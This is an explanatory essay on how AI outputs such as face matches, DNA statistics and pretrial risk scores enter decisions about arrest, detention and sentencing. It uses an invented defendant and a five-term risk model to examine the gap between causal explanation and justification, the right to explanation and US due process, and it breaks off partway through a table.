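# Explaining and justifying AI-assisted decisions about a person's liberty

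## How AI enters decisions about arrest, detention and sentence

Police, courts and prison authorities consult the outputs of AI systems when they decide whom to arrest, detain, sentence or release. These might be a list of faces that resemble a suspect's, a statistic about a DNA sample, or an estimate of the chance that police will arrest a defendant again. Anyone who loses their liberty partly because of such an output will want an explanation they can check and dispute. This is hard to give because often nobody in the courtroom can follow how the software reached its result, and even someone who could would still have to say why the result was a good enough reason to lock a person up. Much of the law and research on the problem comes from the United States.

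"AI" in this field mostly means fairly simple tools. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) describes most of them as conventional statistics, such as regression models, which give each fact about a person a weight and add up the weights to estimate an outcome. *Response to the National Institute of Justice's Request for Input* (2024), by the computing researchers Bliss, Butler and colleagues, applies the term to everything from simple regressions to large language models. It even includes a spreadsheet that automatically calculates a risk score meant to guide a decision. People still disagree about whether the older scoring tools count as AI, but the answer matters little to a defendant, who has the same questions about a score either way.

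### Where an output enters a case

At the start of a case, police may have an image of a suspect's face but no name. An officer submits a still from a security camera, and facial recognition software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for every photograph in a database, and returns the closest candidates with a similarity score for each. An analyst or detective reads the results and decides whom to investigate, whether to ask a judge for a warrant, and eventually whom to arrest. For Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested, the software returned a score of 93 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. That score measures how similar the two images are by the software's own measure, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the picture. That probability also depends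 on how many people are in the database and whether the culprit is among them.

A face recognition search result is supposed to be a lead for starting an investigation. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, traced the failures there to officers who treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for making an arrest. At the end of 2024, the Department of Justice knew of seven publicly reported mistaken arrests linked to face recognition, nearly all of Black people. By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the count at over a dozen. These counts include only publicly reported cases, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

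The Department of Justice found that when police take a full set of fingerprints from someone in custody, software often compares the prints without a human examiner, unless prosecutors plan to offer them as evidence. Partial prints from a crime scene usually still go to a trained examiner.

DNA software comes in later, when prosecutors are building the case for trial. A swab from a door handle or a gun may hold DNA from three or four people, which an analyst can't separate by eye. "Probabilistic genotyping" programs calculate how much more probable the mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if some unknown person had. A laboratory analyst reads that ratio first, followed by the prosecutor, who decides whether to charge or continue the case, and perhaps a judge and jury. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, a later version of the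 computing researchers' response published in Communications of the ACM, warns that many of these forensic programs have not been independently validated. Some were used in thousands of cases before outside studies found important flaws in them.

After an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides whether the defendant goes home to await trial, and on what conditions. Many of them are given a score from a risk assessment tool, a questionnaire or model that estimates the chance of rearrest or of missing court. A common one is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. Its developer, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, to estimate whether people will appear in court and whether they will commit new crimes before trial. Its nine items cover criminal history, the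 current charge and demographics. Because it requires no interview, according to the profile in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a clerk or a computer can score a defendant without questioning them.

Arizona, Kentucky and New Jersey use the PSA, and the National Center for State Courts' *About Risk Assessment* lists dozens of local jurisdictions that also use it. In Texas, a supplier has built it into the software magistrates use to process new arrests, so they get the score "at the point of decision", according to TechShare's *Public Safety Assessment*. California's courts have published checks of four pretrial tools against what defendants went on to do. The four are the PSA, a tool from Ohio and two versions of one from Virginia, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*.

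Officials also use risk scores after conviction. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that judges in nine states, including Arizona, Kentucky and Wisconsin, were receiving risk scores at sentencing. Prison staff consult similar estimates, including forecasts of violence or rule-breaking in prison, when they choose how securely to hold someone. Parole boards consult them when deciding on early release, and probation officers when deciding how closely to supervise someone. The map of tools in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* covers all of these points. Officials have to answer a different question at each one. A bail judge is asking about the next few months, while a sentencing judge also has to decide what punishment the offence deserves, which a forecast of rearrest cannot determine.

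### What agencies were using in 2025 and 2026

Comprehensive figures on the adoption of AI in criminal justice are still lacking, according to a RAND study by Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026). Their study, *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, instead draws on documented deployments, pilots and products on sale, and describes risk assessment and prediction tools as the most mature and most widely deployed class. At the federal level, the Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory had 315 entries, 188 of them in active use, and law enforcement accounted for 62 percent of the deployed ones, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The inventory is incomplete because the department withheld some entries.

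Newer AI tools work with language. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes police departments using software to draft reports, prosecutors using AI to manage evidence and support charging decisions, and courts encountering language models meant to summarise records. The report-writing tools work from the audio of an officer's body camera, a use covered by the case studies in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors and judges may form their first view of a case from a drafted report, yet it is easy to overlook as an AI output because it contains no score or match. Other uses, such as the therapy bots on prison tablets mentioned in the Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System*, have only a distant bearing on anyone's liberty.

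By May 2026, Warren and colleagues had found no justice tool whose makers claimed it could plan and pursue a goal on its own. They advised against building one because it would blur responsibility for harm.

### Two kinds of opacity

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. These two problems have different solutions.

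The first difficulty is complexity. The neural network behind a modern face search may have many millions of weights, and giving the defence all of them would not show why the software ranked one man above another. Bliss and colleagues argued that publishing a deep network's source code and coefficients yields no explanation a human can understand, and leaves out how developers trained the network and what mistakes it might make.

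A secret model may be simple. It may use only a handful of facts, with a weight for each, and still be closed to the defendant because the company that owns it treats the weights as a trade secret. Disclosing the weights solves that problem completely, but a court order to disclose does very little when a model is too complex to understand. The options then are to choose a simpler model or to use a separate method to produce some account of the output afterwards.

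Many products, including commercial face recognition, have both problems. A proprietary tool can still have a published method. The Bureau of Justice Assistance lists the PSA as proprietary, and an agency needs written consent to adopt it, but the foundation behind it published the risk factors and the formula in 2016. Warren and colleagues grade tools on a single scale from "explainable" to "black box". This helps an agency compare products, but a defence lawyer would need to know which of the two problems a low grade reflects.

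The best-known secret model is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which rates people's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It was developed by the company Northpointe, now called Equivant, and was the tool at issue in *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin case on the use of a secret score in sentencing. That same year, Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of those COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61 percent were arrested again. The tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and people still disagree about what counts as a fair score. The reporters could compare the scores with what happened later,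 but neither they nor the people scored could see the weights that produced any individual score.

### The output and the decision

The software produces a number, a list or a draft, and an official with legal authority then decides whether to arrest, detain or sentence someone. Warren and colleagues sort tools by how much they leave to the official, from systems that act with no human involved, through those that need a person's approval, to those that only offer analysis. They also found, in the limited research available, that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice. Police may not always do so. ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) that a detective in Florence, Kentucky, faces a lawsuit for allegedly arresting a man on a face match alone, against a department policy that treats matches only as leads.

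Risk scores add a further step between the model's estimate and the judge's decision. Somebody, usually the developer or the agency, chooses a threshold, the estimated probability above which a case gets the label "high risk". The judge may see only the label. Bliss and colleagues cited experiments in which mock jurors who received such labels greatly overestimated the probabilities behind them. A numbered scale is not much better, because the same score can mean a different risk in different places. A released defendant with a PSA score of 6 was twice as likely to be rearrested in San Francisco as in Kentucky or Kansas. Bliss and colleagues want tools to report something like a 7 percent probability of rearrest for a violent felony, so that the judge knows both the outcome being predicted and how likely it is.

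Bliss and colleagues stressed that even a clear probability is an average rate among people with similar records, and that the judge is responsible for hearing how this defendant differs from them.

### A running example: R.

The defendant R., the model and all its numbers are invented. R. is 21, has three prior arrests and one recorded missed court date, and has no job. Police have arrested R. again, and a judge must decide whether to release R. before trial. The court has a model that estimates the chance of rearrest within a year.

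The tool works in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so that zero means an even chance and anything above zero means more likely than not. The whole model is one line:

log-odds of rearrest = −2.0 + 0.9 (if under 23) + 0.35 × (number of prior arrests) + 0.6 (if there is a missed court date) − 0.5 (if in work)

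For R. the sum goes like this:

| Item | R.'s entry | Amount added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | same for everyone | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Under 23 | yes, 21 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Prior arrests | 3 × 0.35 | +1.05 | −0.05 |
| Missed court date | yes, one on record | +0.6 | 0.55 |
| In work | no | 0 | 0.55 |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), where e is about 2.718, converts log-odds into a probability. For R., the model's estimate is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.55)), or 63 percent. Someone aged 23 or over with no job, no arrests and no missed court date would stay at −2.0, or about 12 percent.

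The threshold for "high risk" is 50 percent, which equals log-odds of zero. R. is above it and gets the same label that a defendant at 51 percent or 95 percent would get.

If the model is well calibrated, about 63 of every 100 people with the same entries as R. would be rearrested within the year. The figure covers arrests of any kind, so an arrest for driving on an expired licence counts the same as one for robbery. It also depends partly on R. having no job. Bliss and colleagues would object to this because they think facts about employment may help in recommending support services but should never count towards detention.

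R.'s lawyer could redo this sum on paper in a minute if given the weights. If the company that supplied the tool kept them secret, the same five-term model would be a black box to R., and the lawyer could argue only with the label "high risk". In either case, the judge still has to decide whether to release R., and can first hear about factors the model leaves out, such as the new charge, the strength of the evidence and whether anyone is willing to make sure R. gets to court.

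## Understanding the cause of a recommendation, and why a cause is not a justification

Given the weights, R.'s lawyer can redo the sum that produces 63 percent. Whether R. then understands the result depends on which of two common tests of understanding is used. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", following Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). Under the other test, a model is interpretable to anyone who can predict its output for a given person.

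The two tests can give different results. Suppose a court clerk has seen hundreds of results from R.'s tool and noticed that jobless defendants under 23 with a missed court date and two prior arrests always get the "high risk" label. The clerk is right, because the tool puts those people at 0.2 in log-odds, or 55 percent. The clerk can predict the label for that group without knowing any of the weights, but doesn't know whether age matters or is only correlated with something that does. R. might be in the opposite position. If told only the three amounts that raised the estimate, R. would know what produced the 63 percent but couldn't predict how having a job would change it.

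For someone facing detention now, I would put the causal test first, as most of the literature does, because the defence can use it to see which facts to check. Prediction matters more to a person who wants to avoid the label next year. The two abilities usually grow together, though. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations to build a stable picture of something, which they can then use to predict and control it.

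### Having the code and understanding the result

Miller's definition includes an observer, so a model can be interpretable to a statistician but not to R. Weights and source code alone would not explain it to R. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review for the European Parliament that distinguishes transparency, meaning access to things like code, documentation and training data, from explainability, which requires information that is meaningful to the person receiving it.

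*Explanation < Justification* (Gillis and Simons, 2019) gives an example of how much a cause can differ from a justification. A driver wakes up in hospital, paralysed after a crash, and asks why it happened. The investigator has left a report on the forces acting on the wheel hub and the molecules of the crash barrier. The report may all be true, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off when the manufacturer had serviced the car a month earlier.

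R.'s formula is much easier to understand than that report, but most defendants still can't use "plus 0.9 in log-odds". Somebody has to translate it, and Miller doubts that the people who build models are the right ones to judge whether a translation works for anyone else. R. need not be the one who understands it, either. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) asks whether technical explanations are useful to the people affected "or proxies thereof", and in a criminal court the obvious proxy is a defence lawyer.

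A person can also understand an explanation without access to the model behind it. R. can understand the sentence "without the missed court date you would have come out just under the line" even if the company keeps every weight secret, but R. then can't check that the sentence is true.

### Why this rather than that

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The finding he stresses most is that when people ask why something happened, they almost always mean why it happened instead of something else they expected. He calls the event that occurred the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". People often leave the foil unstated, even though the answer depends on which foil they have in mind.

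The table shows how much this matters by comparing R. with three foils. The last foil is R. at the previous arrest, assuming the court also scored R. then. At that time, R. had two prior arrests, no missed court date and no job.

| What R. might be asking | The comparison | What accounts for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Why "high risk" rather than not? | R. with no missed court date: 49% | The missed court date, though age or the arrests would serve as well |
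| Why me, when my co-defendant has the same record? | The same entries at age 24: 41% | Age alone |
| Why now, when I was fine last time? | R. at the previous arrest: 40% | One more arrest and the missed court date |

All of these answers are true and come from the same sum. A lawyer would either check the court's attendance records or question whether the tool should use age at all, depending on which answer they were given.

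People also don't want the whole list of causes. Miller found that they expect one or two, and that bias affects which ones an explainer picks. In the first row of the table, removing any one of R.'s youth, the missed date, or two of the three arrests would put R. below the threshold. An official could truthfully name any of these as the cause, but citing R.'s record would sound much better in court than citing R.'s age.

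R.'s lack of a job is a trickier case. In Miller's informal version of a definition by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, a fact caused an outcome if both are real, the outcome would not have occurred had the fact been different, and the account contains nothing irrelevant. With a job, R. would have scored 51 percent, still above the threshold, so being out of work is a cause of the score of 63 but not of the label "high risk". Anyone explaining the result to R. has to say whether they are explaining the score or the label.

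Miller also reports that a statistic is a poor explanation unless it is itself explained. If R. is told that about 63 of every 100 people with the same entries are rearrested, R. will reasonably ask why. The model can't be used to answer this, because its weights record only which facts went together with rearrest in past data. Younger people might get arrested more because they offend more, or because police stop them more, and a weight of 0.9 for being under 23 is compatible with either. R. can therefore know exactly what caused the model's output and still learn very little about what causes crime or arrest.

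### Three questions about R.

Suppose the judge detains R. There are now three things to ask about, and the word "why" covers all of them.

The causes of the 63 percent are the sum, the people who entered the facts, and the people who fitted the weights. Recalculating the sum would show whether this explanation is wrong.

What caused the judge to detain R. is a question about the judge. The cause may have been the label, the new charge, or R.'s manner in court. To find out, a researcher might compare the judge's decisions about similar defendants on either side of the threshold. The judge's own account is also evidence, but it is not conclusive.

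Justifying R.'s detention requires a rule about when the state may hold someone who has not been convicted, and facts about R. that meet the rule. No fact about the software or the judge's mind is enough on its own.

Miller reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett split "why" similarly, into "how come?" and "what for?" Planets are round only because of physics, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them that way. The answer to "how come R. scored 63?" is arithmetic. Both questions can be asked about a judge's order, but a defendant who asks "why are you locking me up?" is usually asking for the judge's reasons.

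Whether a cause explains a decision also depends on the alternative, or foil, that the decision is compared with. In one of Miller's illustrations, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for either. Similarly, "R. is high risk" might explain why the judge didn't simply send R. home. But it is equally a reason for supervised release or a curfew, so it doesn't explain why the judge chose detention instead, which is what R. most wants explained.

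Miller also takes his definition of justification from Biran and Cotton. A justification explains why a decision is good, but need not describe how anyone reached it. The cause of a decision may therefore fail to justify it, and reasons that played no part in causing the decision may justify it.

R.'s age is a cause of the label, because at 23, with the other entries unchanged, R. would score 41 percent and receive no label. But being 21 is a weak reason to detain someone. Youth may be evidence of risk, and risk may be a lawful ground for detention, but justifying R.'s detention this way requires two further premises: that a court may detain people on the basis of group rates, and that a 63 percent chance of any arrest is high enough. The model contains neither premise. If either is false, R.'s age is still a cause of the label but does not justify detention.

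Conversely, a reason can justify a decision without having caused it. Suppose the judge sees "high risk", immediately decides on detention, and afterwards writes that R. has missed court before and that nobody has offered to make sure R. comes back. Those may be good reasons. A missed date bears directly on whether R. will turn up, although the model uses it only to help predict rearrest. But if the judge would have released R. with the same history and no label, the written reasons are a rationalisation. R.'s lawyer could then refute them without changing the judge's mind, because the decision never rested on them.

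### Reasons the person could accept

Tajouri and colleagues base their framework on this distinction. For them, an explanation reports how a decision was actually reached, and it succeeds if the recipient understands it. A justification offers reasons that the affected person could find reasonable. In their example, a bank gives an explanation when it tells a loan applicant that their income is below the level needed to cover the instalments, but the applicant can still ask who set that level and why. To justify the decision, the bank adds that its policy is to avoid loans that would put borrowers in financial difficulty, says where the threshold came from, and mentions what it offers people who narrowly miss it.

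Tajouri and colleagues drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman to distinguish four kinds of justification. A court defending R.'s detention could cite technical soundness (the tool predicted well when tested), a norm (the statute allows detention for danger to the public), or values it hopes R. shares (everyone wants safe streets). Or it could hold an exchange of arguments in which R.'s side responds and the court might change its mind. Tajouri and colleagues think this exchange has particular strengths when the two sides' interests diverge, as they do at a bail hearing.

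The case study is Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions. Its designers defend it as lawful, and rejected applicants mostly don't dispute that. They object because they believe good marks should earn a place on the course of their choice, and proof of legality doesn't answer that objection. Applicants lodge around 23,000 appeals a year with regional commissions. Those who ask a university for its reasons often get a standard letter, since a single department may receive 500 to 1,000 requests. The evidence comes from surveys and other researchers' interviews. Nobody gave different applicants different justifications to see which ones worked, so I would treat the case study as an illustration of the framework more than a test of it.

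I find this account's standard of success the hardest part to apply in a courtroom. A justification works if the recipient comes to see the decision as legitimate, but R. might accept a bad reason out of fear or exhaustion, or reject a good one because it leads to detention. Tajouri and colleagues soften the standard by referring to reasons that a reasonable person could accept, which helps. They also discuss, and reject, Hénin and Le Métayer's requirement that every justification be tied to an outside norm, such as a law. That requirement seems better for detention, because a judge may lock someone up only on grounds that the law allows, however persuasive R. finds some other ground.

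Tajouri and colleagues also warn that a justification may be strategic. Their example is an employer that rejects applicants from poorer districts and says it likes to hire locally to support the community. People in R.'s position cannot detect this from the stated reasons alone, so they need some account of what really drove the decision.

### Good reasons without an explanation

Some philosophers think the demand for explanation is mostly a mistake. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that a reliable model deserves trust if people can justify its use, even if nobody can explain how it works. They draw on the philosophy of action, which distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. They say a decision about someone's life needs normative reasons, and these don't have to come from inside the model.

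Trust doesn't require understanding how something works. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because trials and regulatory approval supported its use. People can also understand a system and still not trust it. If a simple, open and otherwise fair system for allocating donated organs cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, people would stop trusting it because they could see exactly how it worked.

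They also point to the courts. An American appeals judge reviewing a trial judge's ruling asks whether the stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made legal errors, but doesn't try to discover the trial judge's true motives. If courts can accept rulings without knowing judges' true motives, it is fair to ask why they should need to see inside a model.

I agree that R.'s detention is what ultimately needs defending, not the arithmetic. Even a perfect account of the arithmetic could leave the detention indefensible. But records contain errors, so I don't think it follows that R. can do without the account.

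Suppose the missed court date belongs to someone else with a similar name. The correct estimate for R. is then 49 percent, and the label disappears. R. could say where R. was that day if anyone asked. But if the judge cites only the seriousness of the charge, nobody will mention the date, and the error will stay in the file along with the label, which may have shaped how the judge read everything else.

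A hidden factor raises a similar difficulty. A black-box tool might score people from one neighbourhood higher, while judges who follow it always find a respectable reason to write down, such as a prior arrest. Each set of reasons would seem sound on its own. Someone with a few hundred files could compare them and notice that people from elsewhere with the same records were released. Defenders of justifiability can reply that this kind of audit is the proper remedy, and that it never requires examining how the model works. That is a fair reply for an inspector, but R. has only one file and can't make the comparison.

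### Justifying the whole system

Gillis and Simons also put justification above explanation, but they want the system that produces the decisions to be justified. They start from accountability, which they define as a relationship in which one party must justify its conduct to another, who can impose some sanction if the justification is inadequate. An explanation is worth having when it helps with accountability, and can do harm when it distracts from it.

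They imagine Facebook giving users a tool to change their own gender, location or habits and see how their news feed would differ. Users might well feel that the company had explained itself, but they still would not know why it built the feed around engagement. A courthouse could give R. a similar tool, with a screen on which R. adds a job and watches 63 percent fall to 51. R. would learn something about the formula, but not why the court counts an arrest for an expired licence as a danger, or who chose 50 percent as the threshold. If the threshold were 65 percent, R. would not have the label, even with the same record and the same model. Perhaps nobody in the bail hearing could defend the choice of 50 percent.

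Gillis and Simons want institutions to justify their design choices, mainly to regulators with the expertise and power to respond, which isolated individuals lack. They were writing mostly about private companies under European data protection law, but their argument seems at least as strong for courts, which exercise state power.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, give a more detailed list of what an institution should publish: the system's goal, how the designers made that goal measurable, and how well the system achieves it. For R.'s tool, the second item is the most revealing. If the goal is to protect the public until trial, the designers chose a rather different measure, "any arrest within a year". Loi and colleagues observe that an explanation naming the features behind one decision leaves out why anyone should judge people by those features.

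They then conclude that if a model serves a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, and officials use it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including those based on mistaken predictions. This is hard to accept when a person's liberty is at stake. They base the conclusion on John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, in which a fair procedure makes its results fair. If the estimate for people with R.'s entries is accurate, about 37 in every 100 would not be rearrested within the year. On this argument, a court that detained all 100 under a well-designed policy would wrong none of those 37.

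The argument has some merit. Any policy of detaining people for what they might do, whether a judge or a formula applies it, will detain some who would have done nothing, and anyone who accepts preventive detention has accepted that. But the argument works only if the policy itself is justifiable, and for many people the 37 are exactly what makes that doubtful. The argument also leaves out the purpose of a hearing. R. may have something to say that distinguishes R. from the other 99, and consistent use of the model gives nobody a reason to listen to it.

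Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that publishing technical details mostly empowers the experts who can read them. Recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a better result next time, helps them reach their goal but also gives the state more say over how they live. If a child protection system tells parents to stop drinking or to move house, they have little choice but to try, whether or not the advice makes sense to them. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system in terms the public can understand and against standards decided through politics.

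Pamuk discusses a case close to the subject of liberty. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and showed the students neither evidence nor grounds. If it had published the phrases the software weighted most heavily, students would have learned what not to post, but they still wouldn't have known what the government counts as support or who is responsible for the mistakes.

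In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) separate local justifications, which concern one person's outcome, from global ones, which concern the system. They argue that people need both, along with a description of how the system works, and I don't see why a defendant should have to choose between the two levels. They want justifications to include arguments for and against the system and to invite challenge. They also insist that institutions should be mainly responsible for checking whether a system is legitimate. This is a position paper, and its claim that justifications help people decide whether to contest a decision still needs to be tested on defendants.

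### A right to an explanation

Explanations may be useful to R. without R. having a right to one. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) argues that people do have such a right. The argument starts from a general view of rights, on which people have a right when a constraint on decision-makers is necessary to protect an important interest from a serious threat, and the protection isn't too burdensome. The interest here is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which is roughly the ability to present your own interests and values to the people who decide about you, and to adjust your conduct to the rules they apply.

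Vredenburgh argues that the interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people have not chosen to deal with. A criminal court is a very clear example. Someone who dislikes a bank's lending rules can try another bank, but R. can't take the case to a different state. Opacity threatens the interest because R. can't respond to a consideration that nobody has disclosed. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to both causal and normative explanations of the rules, and that institutions can provide them with a tolerable burden.

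Her argument explains why R. needs to know causes as well as reasons. To speak up at the hearing, R. needs to know that the missed date counted. To plan for next year, R. needs to know that another missed date would count again. To argue that the court shouldn't use age, R. needs to know that the court uses it and what the court thinks the rule is for.

Critics mostly object to the idea of a general right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that no such right exists in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. They consider several versions, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason, the idea that those in power owe citizens reasons they can share. They accept that explanations are sometimes valuable, but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or misdirected.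 Their argument about most cases leaves room for exceptions. If anyone has this right, a person whom the state is about to lock up is a strong candidate, and showing that a shopper or a loan applicant lacks it doesn't settle R.'s claim.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral case for explanations requires something that is difficult and perhaps impossible to extract from automated systems, and that it would be better to judge the systems by their outcomes. This difficulty is a serious problem for a face recognition network but not for R.'s tool, whose full explanation fits on one line.

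A decision to detain someone is hard to judge by its outcome. If the judge holds R. until trial, nobody will learn whether R. would have been rearrested after release. Unnecessary detentions, the mistakes that matter most to defendants, therefore don't show up in the data. A review of outcomes could also find that a tool works well overall even though R. is in jail because of someone else's missed court date.

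### Are human judges any clearer?

One objection to almost everything above is that it holds software to a higher standard than people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make this case at length in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. Judgments about who will reoffend draw heavily on impressions and hunches that the person making them may not be aware of. Nobody expects a bail judge to explain what happened in their brain when they made a decision. Courts accept a few paragraphs of reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues think that is usually enough.

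They explain why with another idea of Dennett's, the intentional stance, which means making sense of behaviour through beliefs and desires. For example, Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and wants to save for a house. Listing the states of her neurons would not explain it better. They argue that explanations of algorithms should also aim for the level of beliefs and desires, instead of the machine's internal workings. They say that there should be a right to explanation, and that the dispute is about its form. They worry about a standard like that of a House of Lords committee in 2018, which opposed using any AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a full explanation. Such a rule could keep out a better tool and leave the decision to an equally opaque human.

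Psychologists have some evidence on where the double standard comes from. Young (2022) reports on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. That would explain the double standard, but it wouldn't show whether we demand too much of algorithms or too little of people.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the objection in two premises in order to attack it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to think opaque AI should be more transparent. Even if we grant the first, the second looks shaky to me. If judges are also opaque, we could just as reasonably ask both to be more transparent. Courts already do something about opaque judges, for instance by holding public hearings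 and allowing appeals.

R.'s case involves both a judge and a machine, but the comparison also treats them as alternatives. The judge still has hunches, and the label now influences them. A judge who doesn't know that the label depends on R.'s age can't decide how far to discount it, so the tool's opacity makes the judge's own reasoning harder to follow, even for the judge.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard and argue that algorithms should meet the higher one in two kinds of situation. Pamuk gives one reason why human and algorithmic decisions might differ, which is that a person can argue back to an official, and automation tends to remove that opportunity. Scale is another reason, because a wrong weight in a county's tool affects every young defendant in the county, while a judge with a strange view about 21-year-olds affects only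 the people who come before that judge.

I think Zerilli and colleagues are right that most people want reasons at a human level. But talk of beliefs and desires doesn't suit a scoring tool. The formula has no opinion of R., and an explanation such as "the system considers you irresponsible" would make 0.6 log-odds sound like a judgment of character. Their objection is also aimed at deep networks. They accept that older methods such as regression are at least somewhat open to inspection, and R.'s tool is a regression with five numbers. Even if the double standard argument holds for face recognition, it doesn't give a company a good reason to keep those five numbers secret.

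## Why due process calls for explanations a defendant can contest

In an American court, R.'s best legal argument for seeing those five numbers is the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government, and the Fourteenth bars the states, from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The guarantee binds the government, not the company that sold the tool. It mostly concerns procedure, so a judge can follow a fair one and still detain someone who would have caused no trouble.

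Neither amendment mentions explanations, so R. has to argue that a fair procedure can't work without one, and that "high risk" explains too little for that.

### Notice, a hearing and a neutral judge

By 1868, when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, people already understood due process to include notice, a chance to be heard and a neutral decision-maker, according to Rane's ICML paper *Position* (2025). Notice tells people why the government is about to act against them, and it is useful only if it prepares them to dispute those reasons at the hearing.

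Suppose a clerk hands R. a slip with the words "high risk". That is an explanation of sorts for the detention, but R. can only answer "no, I'm not". If the slip mentions a missed court date, R. can reply that the date was someone else's, or that R. was in hospital, and somebody can check. A lawyer can also raise legal objections if the factors are known. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, note that the federal Bail Reform Act lists what judges should consider, including employment and criminal history. To object that a tool uses a factor missing from such a list, a lawyer has to know that the tool uses it.

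The Supreme Court upheld federal preventive detention in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) partly because defendants at the hearing have a lawyer, can give evidence, and can cross-examine the government's witnesses. If a police officer testifies that R. is dangerous, R.'s lawyer can ask why the officer thinks so. The lawyer can't cross-examine a score, and the closest substitute is to redo the calculation with different entries. The lawyer needs the weights to do that.

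The judge needs these explanations too. If R. proves that the missed court date is a clerical error, a judge who doesn't know how much it added to the score can only guess whether "high risk" still applies. The people who chose the weights and the threshold then make part of the decision, even though they aren't in the courtroom and have heard nothing from R.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2007) argues that individual hearings and public rulemaking both depend on clearly stated reasons, and that automated systems in government agencies combine the two kinds of decision. R.'s tool does too, because its weight for youth is in effect a rule. A bail hearing is an awkward place to debate that rule for the first time.

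### Weighing the safeguards in R.'s case

Due process is flexible, so R. also has to show how much procedure this situation requires. American courts often use a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. The case summary in U.S. Reports lists three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

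A bail court might not use the *Mathews* test. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), four justices applied it to an American citizen held by the military as an enemy combatant. They concluded that he must learn the factual basis for his detention and get a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. But in *Medina v. California* (1992), the Court declined to use *Mathews* to judge a state's rules of criminal procedure and chose a test more favorable to the state. If a court did use *Mathews*, it might analyze R.'s case as follows.

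**The private interest.** R. could spend months in jail without a conviction, and no later ruling could give that time back. In *Mathews*, by contrast, the government could stop the payments before holding a hearing, partly because a claimant who won later would get the missing money back.

**The risk of error and the value of safeguards.** Either of two mistakes would be enough to produce R.'s "high risk" label. The missed court date might belong to someone else, in which case R.'s correct estimate is 49 percent. Or the record might be accurate but the weight for youth too high. If being under 23 should add only 0.3 in this county's own cases, with the other weights unchanged, R.'s log-odds would be −0.05, which is also 49 percent.

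| What R. receives | Someone else's missed date | Youth weight too high for this county |
|---|---|---|
| The label | R. can't discover the mistake | R. can't discover the mistake |
| The label and the entries | R. can deny the date, but can't show that it changes the label | R. can't discover the mistake |
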